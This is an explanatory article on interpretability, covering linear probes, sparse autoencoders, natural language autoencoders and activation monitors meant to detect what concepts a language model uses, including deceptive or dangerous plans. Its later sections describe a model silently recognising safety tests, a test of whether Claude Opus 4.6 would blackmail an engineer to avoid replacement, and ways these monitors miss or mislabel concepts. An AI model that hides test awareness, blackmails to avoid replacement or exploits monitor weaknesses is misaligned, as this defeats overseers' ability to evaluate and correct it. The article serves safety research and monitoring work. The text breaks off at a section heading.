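# Reading which concepts a neural network uses in its reasoning

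## What the 2023 proposal meant by mind-reading

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, the systems of adjustable numbers behind chatbots and most other current AI. Engineers choose how a network learns, but nobody writes down the procedure it ends up following, so researchers have to work out that procedure by examining the trained network. One aim of the field is to identify which concepts a network is using while it works on a problem. AI safety researchers want to know this because a network could give harmless-looking answers while working towards something harmful.

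*Towards Developmental Interpretability* used "mind-reading" to mean being able to tell "which concepts are being deployed in reasoning about which scenarios". Jesse Hoogland, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Daniel Murfet and Stan van Wingerden wanted this ability to catch a network planning something dangerous. They published the post on 12 July 2023 on LessWrong, a discussion forum that covers AI safety research among other subjects.

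The 2023 proposal lists several things that alignment proposals expect from interpretability, with mind-reading placed between detecting deception and detecting situational awareness. Detecting deception means finding out whether a model has learned to compute an answer and then obscure it. Situational awareness means that a model can tell its training from its deployment. The proposal supports all three with a comparison to program verification, which tries to prove software correct. Practitioners in that field know that checking inputs and outputs is generally too little to guarantee what a system does. Mind-reading looks like the broadest of the three, since a deceptive plan is one kind of dangerous plan, and "this is only a test" is one concept such a plan might use.

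### A need without a method

Hoogland and his co-authors devote one sentence to mind-reading and offer no procedure for it. Their programme, developmental interpretability, studies how structure forms in a network during training. It focuses on phase transitions, when a network's internal organisation changes abruptly, and uses mathematics from singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. One of its tools, the learning coefficient, measures roughly how many independent ways of changing the network's parameters would spoil what it has learned. They hoped to use such tools to detect when the structure changes, trace the change to a subset of the parameters, and relate it to whatever else the network computes. Researchers would then know "when and where to look" with other tools.

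Knowing when a network acquired a concept is useful for mind-reading, but it doesn't show whether the network is using that concept now. Training fixes the parameters, and every conversation then uses the same ones. A network that acquires the concept of blackmail in the third week of training has it in every later conversation, including those about gardening, whether or not blackmail plays any part in its answer. The proposal also notes that the search for transitions could itself fail. Important structures might form gradually, with nothing to mark their arrival, or transitions might occur so constantly that nobody could sort through them.

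Timaeus, the research organisation that took up the agenda, has not yet published a method for reading the concepts a model applies to a scenario. The closest work is *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which measured how the parts of a very small language model respond when a given piece of text becomes slightly more common in the training data. It found 510 interpretable clusters, mostly patterns of wording and notation such as sentence openers, brackets after function names, or "thus" and "therefore". *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the same kind of measurement, called a susceptibility, to a model with nine billion parameters, but used it to reweight training examples so that the model relied less on the length and formatting of the answers it was grading.

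The organisation's stated position has also moved towards shaping what a network learns. *Developmental interpretability ≠ interpretability-over-time*, which appeared two years after the proposal, reserves the original name for a narrower procedure, which treats training as an idealised Bayesian process, uses singular learning theory to predict its stages, and then looks for those stages in real training runs. It also extends the ambition from "passive interpretability" to "active control". In 2026 the leaders of Timaeus joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute in a new nonprofit called Sequent (Clark, *Import AI 461*, June 2026). Its founders have since renamed it Resolution. They expect singular learning theory to show when to intervene in training, and look to other research for what the resulting behaviour should be.

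Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, compared these geometric measurements with direct experiments on a model's parts and found that the two often change together during training. But they hold that the geometry alone cannot identify which computation has changed. Identifying it requires examining what the network computes on particular inputs.

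### Activations, concepts and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps one long list of numbers. Every layer reads the lists, computes something from them and adds the result back. In the notation of *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), lightly simplified, the list after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell,$$

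where $a_\ell$ is the contribution of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and $m_\ell$ that of a small network which processes each token's list separately. The list $h_\ell$, for one token at one layer, is an activation. Pythia-1B, the model that Ji and colleagues studied, has 16 layers, so every token of a prompt leaves 16 activations behind it. The ones at the last token matter most for many purposes, because the model must produce its next word from there.

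Here, a concept is a rule that assigns situations to classes. "The user is asking for something harmful" assigns each conversation to yes or no, and "the user's native language" assigns it to Polish, Tamil or English. Formally, a concept is a function $c: S \to C$ from the set of situations $S$ to the set of classes $C$. This definition doesn't refer to a network, so people can decide the right class before examining the model and check a reading against it.

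Researchers often use a cruder definition of a concept. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) ignores context and defines a concept by lists of words for each of its values. For some concepts, ChatGPT supplied the lists of positive and negative adjectives. Word lists may be adequate for sentiment, but they won't work for harmful intent, because a nurse checking a chart and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in the same words. The class depends on the scenario, which is the situation the network is reasoning about when someone reads its activations.

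How could a list of several thousand numbers hold a concept? A widely held hypothesis is that many concepts correspond to directions. A direction is a vector $v$ of the same length as the activation, and the strength of the concept is the sum of products

$$v \cdot h_\ell = v_1 h_{\ell,1} + v_2 h_{\ell,2} + \dots$$

The higher the score, the more strongly the concept is present. (When Hoogland and his co-authors wrote of planning along dangerous "directions", they meant courses of action, not vectors.) Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, found support for the hypothesis in open language models. When users gave only indirect cues, such as a name or an occupation, the models represented the demographic attributes stereotypically associated with those cues along directions in their activations.

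The hypothesis covers many concepts, but perhaps not all. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method for erasing a concept from activations, but it deals only with linear encodings. It leaves open whether training could lead a network to encode a concept nonlinearly, in which case a reader that looks only for directions could miss it.

### Represented and used

Hoogland and his co-authors asked for the concepts "being deployed", not just those present. A concept is present, or *represented*, if someone can decode it from the activations on inputs not used to build the decoder. It is deployed, or *used*, if changing it in the activations changes what the network does.

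Take a user who asks, in slightly foreign English, how many kilometres there are in 30 miles. The missing articles suggest that the user's first language is Polish. Suppose that a simple classifier can recover the native language from the model's activations across a thousand messages of this kind. The concept is then represented. Now an experimenter erases it. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the part of the activation space that carries native language, the experimenter replaces each activation $h$ by

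$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

and lets the model carry on. It still answers "about 48". The information was there and the answer did not depend on it, so for this question the concept is represented but not used.

Next, the same user asks for help with English pronunciation, and the model suggests practising the "th" sounds, which Polish lacks. After the same erasure, it gives generic advice, which shows that it was using the concept this time. A classifier would have reported "Polish" with equal confidence both times, and only erasing the concept from the activations distinguishes the two cases. Whether a concept is used therefore depends on the scenario, so the second "which" in the 2023 definition matters as much as the first.

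In real networks, too, information can be decodable without being used. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets. How deeply the brackets are nested is easy to decode from the networks' activations, yet erasing that information has almost no effect on what they do. They depend much more on attention to the most recent bracket still open. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) is closer to the case of the Polish user. It studies how a model encodes the nationality of the persona it writes as, and notes that decoding shows only that the information is recoverable. Chen and colleagues went further, according to *What gives you away*, a post on how language models form opinions of their users. They decoded attributes such as a user's age, education and socioeconomic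 status, then altered them inside the model, which changed its replies.

An unchanged answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because the erasure may have failed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes an attempt to remove the language of a text from a model's activations. A classifier retrained on the edited activations could still identify the language. A classifier fitted before the edit is a poor check, because the edit can make it fail without removing the information. Ji and colleagues also point out that if several parts of a network do the same job, removing one of them may change nothing.

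Sometimes the experimenter has intervened in the wrong layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), the expertise of a model's conversation partner was easiest to decode at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. The model began to use it only near layer 36. Because each layer adds to the activation instead of replacing it, information written early can persist through dozens of layers before a later layer uses it, and it may never be used.

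Testing whether an answer changes also requires a control, because damaging almost any part of an activation might disturb the output. In *LEACE*, erasing information about parts of speech made language models much worse at predicting text, while erasing a random subspace, the control, made little or no difference. This is good evidence that the models use the part-of-speech information. Another erasure method did considerably more damage on the same task, and using it alone would have led the experimenters to overestimate how much the models rely on parts of speech.

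### Four demands in one sentence

The 2023 definition combines several demands, and a method can meet some without meeting others. To say *which* concepts a network deploys, researchers first need a vocabulary of concepts to choose from. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review to which Hoogland and Murfet also contributed, describes two ways to get one. Researchers can propose human concepts and search the network for matching parts, or they can first break the network into parts and then work out what each part does. The first approach finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. The review gives the example of a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face. A person might simply carry, but the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A vocabulary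 drawn up beforehand would probably have missed it. Starting from the parts avoids this problem, but researchers then have to name what they find, and may name it wrongly.

Showing that a model uses a concept requires more evidence than showing that it represents the concept, and the difference matters for a monitor in practice. A model that summarises a newspaper report about fraud represents the concept of fraud. An alarm that responds to representation alone would go off for every such article, and its operators would soon ignore it.

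A reading also has to be reliable across scenarios. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. A direction labelled "fish" in such a network would score well on photographs of anglers with their catch but could fail on photographs taken in an aquarium. The problem is worse for detectors of dangerous thinking. Real cases have been rare so far, so researchers build these detectors largely on stand-ins such as role-play and lies told on instruction. Tests on these stand-ins cannot establish whether a reading keeps its meaning when the model has its own reasons to deceive.

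The hardest demand is to recognise a plan and its danger. A plan consists of possible future actions that a system represents, evaluates by their predicted consequences and uses to guide what it does. No single concept amounts to a plan. A model may use the concepts "copy the files", "the administrator" and "without being noticed" both when it answers an exam question on computer security and when it prepares to steal the files. The two cases differ in how the model combines the concepts, including who would take the actions, what result it expects and whether that expectation guides its next step. Whether a plan is dangerous depends on its consequences, and a harmful plan can consist entirely of steps that sound harmless. Hoogland and his co-authors wrote of planning that "we believe" is dangerous, so people would still have to judge a plan's consequences even if they could read the plan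 perfectly.

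## Detecting a concept chosen in advance

The most direct way to look for a concept in a network is to collect examples of it and train a small classifier to recognise it in the activations. The simplest such classifier is a *linear probe*.

Suppose that a company wants to know when users ask its model for something harmful. Its researchers collect a few hundred requests and label each one 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. They run every request through the model and save the activation at one layer, often at the last token. They set some examples aside for testing and use the rest to fit a logistic regression, which turns an activation $h$ into a probability:

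$$p(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, and $b$ shifts the result up or down. Fitting adjusts both to make the probability high for examples labelled 1 and low for the others, and leaves the model itself unchanged. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes that the weights form a direction perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes.

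The researchers then choose a threshold, most obviously a probability of 0.5. If a company receives a million harmless requests a day, a probe that wrongly flags 1% of them will raise 10,000 false alarms a day. The company would probably set the threshold higher and accept that the probe will miss more harmful requests.

Researchers also have to decide which tokens to probe. According to *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), Tigges and colleagues found that models tend to summarise the sentiment of a text at punctuation marks and certain nouns, so a probe on other tokens might miss it. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues run a probe on every token a model generates to trace how the probability of a concept rises and falls during the model's reasoning. This takes little extra compute, because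 the model has already computed the activations. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested linear probes to make its safety classifiers cheaper to run.

### A direction from two averages

The difference-of-means method needs no fitting. If $\mu_1$ is the average activation of the positive examples and $\mu_0$ that of the negative ones, the direction is

$$v = \mu_1 - \mu_0.$$

In a toy model whose activations contain only two numbers, two harmful requests give (3,1) and (3,3), and two harmless ones give (1,1) and (1,3). The averages are (3,2) and (1,2), so the direction, which is the difference between them, is (2,0). The second number drops out because it has the same average in both groups. The threshold is the score of the point halfway between the averages, (2,2), which is 2×2 + 0×2 = 4. A new request with the activation (2.5,0) scores 5, so the detector counts it as harmful.

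Suppose the second number tracks how much a request has to do with chemistry, and that the researchers' harmful examples are questions about poisons while their harmless ones are questions about gardening. The harmful examples average (3,3) and the harmless ones (1,1), so the direction becomes (2,2) and the threshold 8. A chemistry teacher's question about how to store acids safely involves little harm but a lot of chemistry, so its numbers are (1,4). It scores 10, and the detector flags it as harmful. The first detector would have scored it 2, below its threshold of 4.

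Testing the flawed detector on more examples from the same collection wouldn't expose the mistake, because harm and chemistry occur together in those examples too. Logistic regression can produce the same flaw. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a detector trained on hate speech that flags harmless conversations about ethnic cultures. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) warns more generally that extracted concepts may be brittle when the input changes and may not carry over to new domains. Researchers can add harmless chemistry questions and harmful gardening questions to the training set, but this only addresses confusions they have foreseen.

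### Paired prompts

In 2023 Zou and colleagues introduced *representation reading*. *An Introduction to Representation Engineering* describes how researchers write pairs of prompts meant to differ only in the concept, such as the same task with an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They run both prompts through the network, record the activations and look for a vector that describes how the activations differ.

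Zou and colleagues used the first principal component. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two activations of pair $i$, this is the vector $v$ of length 1 that makes

$$\sum_i (v \cdot d_i)^2$$

as large as possible. In other words, it is the line along which the differences are greatest overall. Squaring removes the sign, so $v$ and $-v$ do equally well. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) settles the matter by choosing the sign that makes the scores correlate positively with the labels. The result is a reading vector, and its product with a new activation gives the strength of the concept.

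The method depends heavily on well-matched pairs. If the topic also differs within two pairs, their differences might be (2,4) and (2,−4), with the concept on the first axis and the topic on the second. Averaging them gives (2,0), which is the concept. But the sum of squares is 8 along the first axis and 32 along the second, so the principal component points along the topic and ignores the concept. Even well-matched pairs leave some doubt about what differs between them. For example, a model that follows an instruction to be dishonest is also playing a role, and the vector may reflect that.

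### Recursive Feature Machines

A newer way of finding the direction starts with a more flexible predictor, one that can follow curved boundaries between the classes. A Recursive Feature Machine first predicts the label of an activation from the labels of similar training examples. It then works out, at each example, which small changes to the activation would change the prediction $f$ most. This is the gradient, $\nabla f$. Averaging over the $n$ examples gives a matrix:

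$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\, \nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

If the prediction depends only on the first of two numbers, every gradient has the form $(g_i, 0)$, so the leading eigenvector of $M$ is $(1, 0)$. This is the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive. The machine uses $M$ to redefine which examples count as similar, refits the predictor, and repeats. The leading eigenvector from the best round becomes the concept vector, so the result is a single direction even though the predictor is nonlinear.

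Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, Enric Boix-Adserà and Mikhail Belkin applied this to large language models in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which *Science* published in February 2026. They extracted 512 concepts in five classes: fears, kinds of expert, moods, preferences for places, and personas. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* reports that the training data for "conspiracy theorist" were 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 that were not. Extracting a concept took less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. The researchers used open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, and could not test closed ones such as Claude.

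The paper's results on these hundreds of concepts are mostly about steering. Its monitoring tests covered hallucinations, which are false or misleading answers, and toxic content. In these tests, predictors built from the concept representations were more accurate than models that judged the outputs directly. This is useful for monitoring, but if the judging models hadn't learned from the same labelled examples, some of the predictors' advantage may come from their training rather than from access to the activations.

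### What a probe's accuracy measures

Even an accurate probe may reveal less about the model than it seems to. In language models with seven or eight billion parameters, each activation vector typically contains between 3,000 and 8,000 numbers. With that many dimensions and only 200 training examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore uninformative, and researchers have to test the probe on new ones.

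New examples don't remove the difficulty entirely. Activations retain much information about the words in the prompt. A large enough probe could recover the words, learn from the labels what sarcasm is, and detect sarcasm in the activations of a model that never distinguished it from sincerity. Its accuracy would then reflect what the probe had learned. This is the main argument for small probes. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, so the model must already have done most of the computation needed to identify the concept. However, a linear probe can miss concepts that are encoded nonlinearly.

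Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The experimenter gives every word an arbitrary label, such as 1 for "table" and 0 for "river", and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. These labels played no part in the model's training, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real concept and 94% on the arbitrary labels, while a smaller one scores 95% and 60%. The smaller probe is the better instrument, despite its lower accuracy on the concept, because its score depends much less on memorising.

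A third check is to train a classifier on the raw input. If a classifier that only counts words detects fraudulent emails as well as the probe does, the probe's accuracy is no evidence that the model has a concept of fraud. The model may still have one, but showing it would require different examples, such as fraudulent and honest emails with similar vocabulary.

### How much the original computation adds

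Comparisons with text baselines don't show whether a monitor benefits from the particular computation that led to a model's answer. Oldfield, Im and colleagues tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (October 2026). Four open models read anecdotes from online forums and judged whether the writer was in the wrong, once without a hint from the user about the answer and once with one. A monitor then had to determine, from the run with the hint, whether the hint had changed the model's answer. The experimenters switched off written reasoning so that the monitor couldn't just read an explanation.

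These monitors were more powerful than linear probes. Each was a small set of extra weights inside the model that became active only after the conversation ended and could use the model's internal record of the whole conversation. In a preliminary test, they could detect whether someone had added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, although the text contained no evidence of either. They could therefore read internal states when the task required it.

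The experimenters trained other monitors to predict the same behaviour from altered versions of the conversation. One version paraphrased the user's text, another put the whole exchange, word for word, into a single message, and a third added an instruction telling the model it was seeing a replay. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 for random guessing), which is the probability that a monitor ranks a random case in which the hint changed the answer above a random case in which it didn't.

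| What the monitor had to work with | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Replay with an added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Only how strongly the original run favoured its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

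The original run beat the strongest altered version every time, but never by more than 0.014. A monitor can therefore predict what a model did without reading the computation that caused it, so high accuracy at predicting behaviour is weak evidence that the monitor has found the concepts the model was using. This doesn't mean that activations are useless, since the monitors of the altered versions also read activations from the same model.

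The original run mattered more in cases where a paraphrase changed whether the hint made a difference, which suggests that the exact wording had tipped the decision. All the monitors did worse on these cases, but those trained on the original run had the highest average score for every model, often by a larger margin than before. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know why. Their second task, in which an agent decides whether to accept a code change, also allows only two answers, so it is unclear how far the findings apply to plans with many steps.

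### Combining concepts with rules

A detector for a broad category such as "scams" has to learn from examples that mix many topics and actions, and it can easily latch on to the wrong ones. Rozenfeld and colleagues split such categories into smaller parts. Their system, GAVEL, has detectors for 23 "cognitive elements", among them making a threat, creating content, telling someone to click on something, and the topic of taxation. Rules then combine these elements with AND, OR and NOT. The rule for a scammer posing as the tax authority is

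$$\text{threaten} \wedge \text{taxation}.$$

The rule for racist content requires three elements: content creation, the topic of ethnic or racial identity, and either a threat or hate speech. A question about the history of an ethnic group contains only some of these, so the rule should not flag it. Combining elements partly captures the scenario as well as the concept, because the effect of each element depends on which others are present.

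To train the detectors, the team generated 300 short texts for each element and prompted the model to think about that element while revising them. They recorded the attention contributions $a_\ell$ at several layers and trained a small recurrent network on them to identify which elements are present at each token. The texts and rules can be reused with other models, but each new model needs its own detector, and a reading validated on one model may fail on a model trained differently.

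The main test covered nine kinds of misuse, with 150 conversations showing each kind and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. On Mistral-7B, GAVEL's average false alarm rate rounded to zero. A classifier trained on the activations of whole misuse categories averaged 7%, and reached 35% for phishing. The comparison supports splitting categories up. But GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, and GAVEL did worse on conversations from elsewhere, raising false alarms on 0.8% of those from one public collection and 8.8% of those from another, UltraChat.

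The rules also leave out how the elements relate to each other. In the experiments, a rule usually checked only whether each element had appeared somewhere in the conversation. A user who asks for a threatening speech by a film villain and later for help with a tax return could therefore satisfy the rule for tax scams. In another test, GAVEL caught 73% of conversations in which a model worked self-promotion into medical advice, while GPT-4 caught 24% by reading the text. GAVEL did this by detecting trust-building together with the topic of healthcare, but a good doctor's conversations would probably contain both as well.

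## Finding concepts nobody chose in advance

A probe can detect only the concept that its labels describe. Probes for deception, threats and harmful requests might not reveal that a model had begun to flatter whoever graded its answers. To train a probe for flattery, someone would first have to suspect it and collect examples. Unsupervised methods don't need labels because they look for structure in the activations themselves.

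### Sparse autoencoders

A popular method of this kind is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few items in a large dictionary. Each item is a *feature* with its own direction $d_i$. The encoder computes how active each feature is, and the decoder adds up the directions in those proportions:

$$f_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat{h} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

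Here $e_i$ and $b_i$ do for feature $i$ what the weights and the shift do in a probe, and $c$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active features}).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda$ to the loss for every active feature. Without this penalty, the SAE could rebuild each activation from thousands of features at once, and none of them would have to mean anything on its own.

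Suppose an activation is (3,4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1,0) for threats, (0,1) for taxation and (0.6,0.8) for tax scams. The SAE can rebuild the activation perfectly as 3 parts threat and 4 parts taxation, or as 5 parts tax scam. Training favors the second version because it uses only one feature. If tax scams are common in the training data, this can lead the SAE to learn a feature for them, even if people would find separate features for threats and taxation more useful.

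Training gives each feature a direction but no name. To label a feature, researchers usually show a language model some passages that activate the feature to different degrees and others that don't activate it, then ask the model to describe what activates it. They can test the label by asking the model to use it to predict the feature's activity on new passages. Labels can still be wrong: *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but had been automatically labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

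### Two comparisons with linear probes

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt. They expected SAEs to help because a detector that uses a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses thousands of raw activations.

The team took harmful and harmless requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and made them harder to tell apart. They added jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) to some harmful requests. They also turned harmful text into harmless requests, for example by asking how many words it contained. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other datasets and used other jailbreaks and other harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals.

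The linear probe was almost perfect on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Linear probes trained on the SAE's rebuilt activations lost only about 0.002 of AUROC on familiar prompts but 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded some information relevant to harmful intent.

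Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They couldn't tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept of harmful intent or whether the model had no single concept of it. If the model has no single concept, a linear probe can still succeed by adding up many weaker clues.

Kantamneni and colleagues looked more widely for an advantage from SAE probes, using 113 classification tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They made the tasks harder in four ways: giving the probes few training examples, making one class much rarer than the other, flipping some of the labels, or testing on prompts unlike those used in training. For the first two, they tried several methods and kept the one that did best on validation data, as a practitioner might, once with SAE probes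 among the candidates and once without. For the other two, validation data would have been misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of the four conditions. Even with plentiful, balanced data, where the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average score. One feature was labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms, which was correct but too broad. It scored 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

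Kantamneni and colleagues also found a possible reason for earlier reports that SAEs did better. When the SAE probes could use every token and the ordinary probes only the last one, the SAE probes did better on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. Once the ordinary probes could use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7%. The researchers still call their work a single data point and not a wholesale critique of SAEs.

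### The case for discovery

Both comparisons used concepts that people had already labelled, where a probe should be strongest. In a comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels's post about their results, one reader argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse than a probe, because the model might not represent the chosen concept in a few features at the layer tested. According to another comment, the results admittedly matter little to someone who wants SAEs only for discovery. But SAEs become much less useful in practice if they capture the model's own concepts and not the ones people want to detect.

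The DeepMind team itself made a small discovery with its SAE. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the SAE contributed to those probes' success. Kantamneni and Engels could find similar flaws without an SAE by running an ordinary probe over a large collection of text and looking at where it responded most. But they suspect this method would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest influence on the probe.

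Researchers at Anthropic still use SAEs in this exploratory way, looking for important features in transcripts of worrying behaviour and then reusing those features as probes (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026, in *Circuits Updates*). Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words, so they trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of the conversation. In one test, a model wrongly claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's most active features were about digits and arithmetic, while the averaged SAE's top feature was for incorrect answers to number puzzles.

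### Natural language autoencoders

SAE features still need somebody to interpret them. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces an English description directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives one activation, inserted into a fixed prompt where a word would normally go, and writes a description $z$. It doesn't see the conversation that the activation came from. The *reconstructor* $R$, a copy cut off at the layer under study, turns the description back into an activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

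$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h_\ell - R(z)\|^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by trial and error. The verbalizer produces several descriptions of an activation and receives a higher reward for those that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation more accurately. The hope is that a description good enough to rebuild the activation contains much of the information in it.

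This loss does not require the description to be true, or even readable. Untrained verbalizers wrote nonsense because they had never received an activation in place of a word. The team therefore gave both models a warm start, using summaries of text snippets written by Claude Opus 4.5. Its instructions were to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet ended. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. The main training followed, with a penalty that helped keep the descriptions readable.

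The team measured success as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell\|^2},$$

where $\bar{h}_\ell$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0 and perfect reconstruction 1. The warm start reached 0.3 to 0.4 and the finished NLAs 0.6 to 0.8.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. When researchers investigated, the NLA's descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it, apparently because the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A probe for the user's supposed native language could have revealed the same inference,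 but the researchers would have needed a reason to build one.

### Confabulation

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a high FVE does not show that the descriptions are true, because FVE measures only how closely vectors match. Slava Chalnev independently developed a closely related method at about the same time, and it had the same limitation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions from Chalnev's method were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

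*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a more direct test. The experimenters trained an NLA for a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, but asked Claude to fill the warm-start summaries with false statements. A Claude judge rated 99.3% of this NLA's claims as false, yet it reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA with a normal start. Even with the normal start, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

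False descriptions may rebuild an activation so well because a few correct details account for most of the score. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, and another NLA, whose warm start covered only the end of each text, reached 0.67. The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's version, and larger NLAs do better. In the NLA for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details.

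Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call these false claims confabulations. For example, the NLA described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular royal chronicle that the text did not mention. They compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring across several tokens were more likely to be true. In practice, they read the descriptions for recurring themes and distrust isolated details.

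These accuracy figures all concern claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can check. A description may also make claims about the model's own thinking, such as that it suspects a trap, and there is no text to check those against. Nobody knows whether such claims are as reliable as claims about themes, or only as reliable as claims about details.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

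A model that recognises safety tests might behave well only during them. If it writes that it suspects a test, the testers can take that into account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for cases in which Opus 4.6 suspected a test without saying so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to an evaluation.

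This measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts as showing awareness of being tested on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its responses. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the NLA had probably picked up the topic rather than a suspicion of being tested.

The measure instead undercounted suspicion on a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The model stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Checking fifty tokens can easily miss a short remark in a response thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right beside such remarks didn't mention a test. A concept's absence from the descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't representing it. Checking every token is often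 impractical, because the verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for each activation.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the team tried to change its beliefs. They steered the model with a vector associated with being tested. Adding the vector to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real use, the measure fell or stayed the same each time, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

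These experiments show that the measure tracks some internal difference between tests and real use, but they don't establish that this difference is a belief. Some descriptions named the benchmark the question came from, and a verbalizer that began as a copy of Opus might recognise a benchmark's style even if the model under study suspects nothing. The team accepts that verbalizers may infer more than an activation contains. It warns that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model is 20% confident that it is being tested, and recommends using the measure only for comparisons.

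### An audit of a hidden objective

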